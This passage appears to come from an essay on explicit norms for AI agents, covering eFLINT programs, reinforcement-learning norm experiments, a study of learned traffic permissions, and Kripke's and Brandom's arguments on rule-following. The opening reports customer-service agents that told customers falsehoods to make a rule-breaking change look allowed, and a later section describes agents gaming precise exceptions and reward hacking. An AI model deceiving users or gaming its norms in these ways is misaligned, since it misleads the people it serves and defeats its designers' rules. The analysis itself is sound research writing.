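Some of the customer-service agents that broke a rule first told the customer something false that, if true, would have made the change permissible. A program that read the booking date from the company's records and blocked late changes would have stopped them whatever they said. Writing the rule into an agent's instructions and building such a program both supply the rule explicitly, but only the program works regardless of how the agent interprets it.

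### Four meanings of "explicit"

| Where the rule is | Example | What interprets it in a new case |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Someone pastes the club's rules above a question about an invoice | The language model |
| In the training text | Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models | The language model |
| In a formal language | A line of code makes a duty depend on an election result | A conventional program that runs the code |
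| In a separate check | Software compares each payment with the limit before the bank receives it | The checking software |

A model given a rule in its prompt still has to read it correctly and act on that reading. Training text leaves the model even more to work out. Anthropic's constitution keeps some firm rules for high-stakes cases, but it mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Even a model that had absorbed these reasons perfectly would have to decide what they require in cases nobody described.

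Formal rules and separate checks avoid this dependence at the moment the rule applies. They often go together, since running formal rules is an easy way to build a check. But a separate component avoids the dependence only if it isn't itself a language model. In the debate experiment, the modules that rewrote a newcomer's messages were separate from the newcomer, but they were also language models and often misread the hidden rule.

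### A duty in a few lines of code

The following eFLINT program for the gardening club follows the pattern of the auction program that van Binsbergen and colleagues use to explain the language.

```
Fact elected
Fact excused
Fact committee
Bool accounts-overdue

Fact treasurer Derived from elected

Duty file-accounts Holder treasurer Claimant committee
  Holds when treasurer && committee && Not(excused(treasurer))
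  Violated when accounts-overdue()
```

The first four lines name the facts that somebody has to enter. The line about the treasurer is a count-as rule, because it turns the fact that someone won an election into the status of treasurer. The last three lines are a regulative rule that gives whoever is treasurer a duty to the committee to file the accounts. "Not(excused(treasurer))" adds an exception that removes the duty if the treasurer is excused.

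A plus sign records a fact and a minus sign withdraws it:

| Entry | Who is treasurer | Who must file the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| +committee(Board). +elected(Ana). | Ana | Ana |
| +excused(Ana). | Ana | Nobody |
| -elected(Ana). +elected(Ben). | Ben | Ben |

The program contains nothing about what treasurers usually do, and the duty passes to Ben before he has done anything. But if nobody enters the result of the vote, the program still treats Ana as treasurer. A programmer can reduce this risk by declaring the fact "elected" *open*. The program then stops when it needs the result and requests it from whatever system keeps the register.

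Count-as rules are easy to overlook, but a program may need them to recognize that a norm has been violated. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that forbids violating patients' privacy. A program given only that rule and the fact that someone opened file X would find no violation. It also needs the rule that opening file X counts as violating privacy.

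Duties can also arise from acts. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) includes a small eFLINT program in which asking a sibling for help gives the sibling a duty to help. To program such a power, the programmer has to decide whether a £600 expense claim is forbidden or void, which the club's ledger left open. In eFLINT, an act that breaks the rules counts as a violation but still takes effect, so by default the claim would be a breach and the club would owe the money. To make the claim void, the programmer has to attach a condition to the effect. Without a similar condition, Ana's signature would still put the club in debt after the members had voted her out.

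*Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool* (Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes a prototype that uses eFLINT to help civil servants decide on relief from municipal taxes. It shows a blue button for each act the rules currently allow and a red button for each act they don't. If the official presses a red button and confirms the choice, the act goes ahead and the tool records a violation. When the income limit changes, someone edits one number and the tool applies the new limit. A model that had learned the old limit from past decisions would need decisions made under the new limit to learn from.

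Formal rules also work outside the laboratory. Van Binsbergen and colleagues describe a Dutch data-exchange platform whose rules, including parts of European privacy law, came to 1,543 lines of eFLINT in April 2026. The most complex of the four test cases they timed took less than four seconds.

### Rules that defeat other rules

In the club's program, the exception is part of the rule it limits, but Neufeld uses a *defeasible* logic, in which an exception can be a separate rule. A program using this logic can conclude that an act is obligatory only if the conditions of a supporting rule hold and it can set aside every opposing rule. It can set aside an opposing rule if that rule's conditions fail or a stronger rule overrides it. A strong permission can take the form of a *defeater*, which blocks a prohibition without making the act obligatory.

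One of Neufeld's test cases is a game in which a merchant crosses a forest and collects goods to sell. The merchant must be environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counts as deforestation, which counts as not being environmentally friendly, but a merchant carrying no wood may pick some up. A merchant who obeys these rules and wants to make money should therefore arrive at the market with exactly one piece of wood, which makes compliance easy to check.

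The exception may also let the merchant evade the rule. The merchant earns points for each piece of wood it picks up and can empty its bag at any time. Under the rules as Neufeld lists them, it could drop each piece before taking the next and clear much of the forest without a violation. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls the gaming of norms by trained agents *norm avoidance* and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designer wanted. Writing a rule down doesn't prevent this and may even make it easier, because a precise exception gives the agent a specific condition it can learn to bring about.

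### What reward-trained agents lack

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. A designer can add a norm by subtracting reward for violations. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent trained this way never forms normative principles, so it can't reason with them, weigh them against each other or cite them to justify what it did. Neufeld similarly objects that such an agent contains only estimates of how much reward each action will bring.

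Two of Neufeld's versions of the arcade game Pac-Man show why this could matter. In one, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. In the other, Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. The two sets of rules require the same conduct, so penalties for violations would train the same agent. If a designer later added a second kind of person to the game, only the rule about benevolence would protect it. A reader could tell which version was in force from the written rules, but not from the agent's reward estimates alone.

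Scheutz and Little assert their claim about reinforcement learning without testing it. The claim also fits language models badly, because a language model can cite rules and discuss how they conflict, although the rule it cites may not be what guided its action. The more defensible complaint is that people can't easily find out which principle, if any, a trained network follows.

Explicit norms can still have the wrong content. Scheutz and Little's own program infers norms from how experts shop in a simulated supermarket. If every expert takes the same action in a given situation, the program records it as obligatory. If they take different actions, it records each as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden. They report that an agent with these norms learned to shop faster than ordinary methods allow and violated none of the shop's rules. But they admit that a supposedly obligatory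 action may just have been the best one available. Applied to the gardening club, the same method would forbid the treasurer to pay out £300, because she never has. The norms would be explicit and open to inspection, but they would still have the problems of norms inferred from conduct.

Explicit norms can also go wrong when they control training. In some of Neufeld's experiments, the program blocked forbidden moves while the agent learned. This worked under perfect conditions, but when every available move could break some rule, or in other unusual cases, it either failed to help or let the agent learn violations that the program didn't detect. Neufeld got the best results by combining a check on each action with training that penalised violations.

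### One written rule and 300 drivers

In *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication*, Sulc (2026) combined data with a written rule to learn which moves are permitted at a pedestrian crossing. The data came from 300 simulated drivers who always obeyed a norm that the learner never saw. Under this norm, drivers could always wait at the stop line but could not stop on the crossing. They could enter it only on green, with no pedestrian within 3 metres and no emergency vehicle nearby.

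Sulc's model gives every move a number from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). Suppose a car is waiting at a red light and the model currently gives 1 to waiting, 0.9 to driving off once the light is green and 0.6 to driving through on red. The written rule is "if the light is red, do not move". For each move, the model calculates

1 − permission + obedience,

where obedience is 1 if the move fits the rule and 0 if it breaks it, and any total above 1 counts as 1. This gives 1, 1 and 0.4. An obligation has to hold after every permitted move, so its truth value is roughly the lowest of these numbers, 0.4. Training tries to bring the value up to 1, and the only way to do so is to lower the permission to drive through on red. In Sulc's example it falls from 0.6 to about 0.03, while driving off on green stays at 0.9.

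In the main study, a situation consisted of the car's position, the type of vehicle, the light, the distance to the nearest pedestrian and whether an emergency vehicle was present. The model calculated permissions from these features, so it could give an answer for situations it had never encountered. About 81 of the 216 situations used in training never occurred in the data, including every one with a green light and a pedestrian within 3 metres. The written rule, "never be on the crossing while a pedestrian is on it", was correct but did not cover pedestrians 1 or 2 metres away. Sulc also supplied the assumption that some move is always permitted.

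The table shows how often four models classed a move, or a whole driver, as violating the norm:

| Model | Entering with a pedestrian on the crossing | Entering with a pedestrian 1–2 m away | Lawful waiting | Lawful drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of observed moves, all others forbidden | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Network trained on drivers only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
| Same network, with the rule applied afterwards | 100% | 0% | 100% | 38% |
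| Network trained with the rule and the assumption | 100% | 29% | 24% | 20% |

The network that learned only from drivers permitted every car to drive at a pedestrian when the light was green, because green nearly always meant "go" in its data. Adding the written rule corrected this, but the perfect score was not learned, since Sulc's model sets the permission for any move that breaks the rule to zero.

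The other columns are more informative. Training with the rule made the model somewhat more cautious about pedestrians near the crossing, whom the rule doesn't mention, although the 29% figure varied widely between runs. The model also inferred that a car may wait for a pedestrian at a green light, which no driver in the data had done. Waiting was the only option left, because the rule forbade entering and some move had to be permitted.

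No model learned that a driver may wait at a green light even when the nearest pedestrian is far away. The norm permits this, but no driver ever did it, and neither the rule nor the assumption implies it. The training also counted any move that drivers never made in a situation they did encounter as forbidden, so it taught the model that this waiting was a violation, just as Scheutz and Little's method would. An unused permission has to come from a source other than conduct, and nobody had written this one down.

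Sulc calls the case studies "illustrations, not benchmarks" and reports that simpler methods often do as well. For example, the plain list of observed moves also caught the violations near the data. The assumption that some move is always permitted holds for this crossing because Sulc wrote the norm that way. This assumption resembles the ban on conflicting obligations in standard deontic logic, but it would be false in Neufeld's games, where the agent sometimes has no lawful move. Sulc also warns that if a written rule is wrong, the model will fit the wrong rule and nothing in the training will reveal the error.

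### Getting rules into code

Alcaraz points out that people often have to write formal norms by hand, and that finding all the exceptions, and the exceptions to those, may be even harder. Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, gave this work to a language model. Their system extracted 443 rules from 1,663 sentences of a university's policies. It correctly distinguished obligations, permissions and prohibitions 86.9% of the time, and it translated 79.2% of the rules into formal logic by its main route.

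The same system did badly on 200 lease clauses, scoring 0.038 out of 1 for recognising permissions. Leases often grant a permission with the words "shall be entitled to", but the system had instructions to treat "shall" as a sign of obligation. These instructions built the same keyword bias into the formal rules, so the translation into code brings back the learned reading that formal rules were supposed to avoid.

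Translating a rule first lets someone check it before anyone relies on it, and any correction carries over to later questions. A model that rereads the lease for each question could misread it on any of them. DeonticBench's Prolog results varied greatly between tasks, which is a reason to check translations.

### Words with unsettled edges

The club's program excuses a treasurer when someone enters "excused". Suppose the rulebook says that serious illness is an excuse. Pneumonia clearly qualifies and a cold clearly doesn't, but people could reasonably disagree about three weeks of migraines. Hart called this the *open texture* of rules, adapting a term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. General words have clear cases, but eventually a case comes up where nobody has settled whether the word applies. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may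 or may not cover roller skates.

When norms are written as code, someone still has to interpret their vague terms. In van Binsbergen and colleagues' auction program, a bidder violates the duty to pay when there is an "undue payment delay", but the program only stores whether there has been one. Someone has to decide whether three weeks is too long. European privacy law uses "undue delay" in the same way, and eFLINT lets an organisation add its own definition in a separate file.

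The club could define serious illness as more than 14 days off work. The program could then apply the rule without help, but it would not excuse a treasurer who spent ten days in intensive care. The committee could instead decide each case, which is slower but allows it to consider facts that nobody foresaw. A language model could also decide, but then applying the rule would again depend on a learned interpretation. The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and for a gardening club's accounts, the 14-day definition is probably fine.

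### When rules conflict

Neufeld opens with Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround*, in which a robot has to obey orders and protect itself, with obedience normally taking priority. The robot is sent to fetch selenium from a dangerous deposit, but its orders are incomplete, which weakens the law about obedience. The law about self-protection is unusually strong for this robot because it was so expensive to build. The two laws therefore balance despite their ranking, and the robot circles the deposit indefinitely.

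Ranking rules by comparing them in pairs also takes a lot of work. The university's 443 rules would make 443 × 442 / 2 = 97,903 pairs, though most would never conflict. Lawyers instead use general principles, such as preferring later rules to earlier ones and specific rules to general ones. These principles can conflict, for example when an older rule is specific and a newer one is general.

eFLINT has no explicit way to rank norms. It has no separate notion of prohibition either, because an act is prohibited simply if it isn't permitted. Van Binsbergen and colleagues suggest that a future language could represent permissions and prohibitions separately, so that they could conflict and a priority rule could decide between them.

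When every move breaks some rule, Neufeld's program picks the one that breaks the fewest. That is sensible if the rules matter about equally, but if they don't, the program could choose one serious violation over two trivial ones. The result can also depend on how people write the rules. If the club splits "file complete accounts by March" into a rule about completeness and a rule about the deadline, neglecting the accounts becomes two violations instead of one, although the treasurer's duties are the same.

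### Plus and quus

Even a clear rule with no exceptions or competing rules has to be applied. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. He continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher objects, he replies that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can give him a second rule for following the first, but he could interpret that in an unexpected way too.

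The American philosopher Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, which works like this:

- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both numbers are less than 57.
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

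Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. If you meant quus, you should have answered 5.

This goes further than the problem of the two doors, where the village hall either had a ban or didn't, but the visitors' conduct could not reveal which. Kripke's sceptic grants you every fact about your past behaviour and your mind, and asks which of them makes it true that you meant plus. You might say that you learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can give "count" a strange meaning as well. You might say you were always disposed to answer 125. But people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a one, so being disposed to give an answer doesn't make it the one you should give.

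Kripke's answer, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, was that no fact about a person considered alone determines whether they mean plus or quus. A community treats someone as meaning plus as long as their answers agree with its own often enough, and corrects them when they don't. Many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein held this view. Others reject the sceptical argument. David Lewis, for example, replied that plus is a more natural function than quus and therefore the better candidate for what people mean.

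Lewis's reply may work for arithmetic, but it is less help with norms, because many real norms look more like quus than plus. The rule "Pay any invoice up to £500, and above that ask the committee" changes abruptly at an arbitrary point. Someone who had seen the treasurer deal only with small invoices and continued the pattern in the most natural way would get the large ones wrong.

Kripke held that the argument applies even to a computer that simply runs the code, because machines break down, and what a machine does can't by itself determine which of its outputs are malfunctions. A more ordinary example is eFLINT, which has two interpreters that give different results for some programs. One such program makes a bidder the auctioneer if nobody else is. In the original interpreter, one of the bidders becomes the auctioneer, and nothing in the code lets a reader predict which. The newer one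 treats each possible choice as a separate answer, which reveals that the program is ambiguous. The code is the same in both cases, so people had to decide which interpreter treats it correctly.

### Brandom's argument

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), used considerations like these against two opposite views of norms.

According to one view, a norm is a regularity in what people do. Brandom objected that any stretch of conduct fits many regularities. If a treasurer's payments have all been under £200, they fit "pays up to £200", "pays up to £500" and "pays up to £200 until June and anything afterwards". Whatever she does next will continue some pattern. The view therefore needs something other than the payments themselves to pick out the pattern she is supposed to continue.

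Brandom concluded that some norms must be implicit in what people do before anyone can state a rule. He rejected the view that a norm is always an explicit rule, such as a line in a club's rulebook, because people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. If correct application always depended on another explicit rule, applying that second rule correctly would require a third, and so on without end.

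Brandom's alternative was that statuses depend on what participants hold one another to. People treat each other as committed to some things and entitled to others, and they keep track of both as players keep score in a game. Holding someone to a norm need not involve force. In one of his examples, people may enter a hut only if they show a leaf from a certain tree. The others might beat anyone who enters without a leaf, or stop treating that person as entitled to attend a festival. The second response is itself a change of status, so someone who recorded only blows and fines would miss it.

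On this account, the water rule that nobody in the gardening club obeys binds the members only if they still treat one another as bound by it, which is plausible. The account also explains why apologies and excuses are such good evidence, since people who make them are treating themselves as bound.

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued in 2003 that Brandom's account fails by his own standards. One way to press the point is to ask what holding someone to a norm involves. If it is only a tendency to react in certain ways, then any finite set of reactions also fits many patterns, and Brandom's argument against regularities applies to his own view. If it means reacting *correctly*, Brandom has used the idea of a norm to explain norms. He accepted that his explanation never leaves normative language, and he did not think it had to. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe how norms relate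 to one another, but it does not explain how norms arise from facts that involve none.

The argument about rules doesn't depend on Brandom's alternative, so this objection doesn't defeat it. Written rules are still useful, because people agree about most cases without a further rule. When the members disagree about whether migraines are a serious illness, they can ask the committee, and its decision is final because they treat it as final. A club that put its rules into code would still need someone to make such decisions and enter them.
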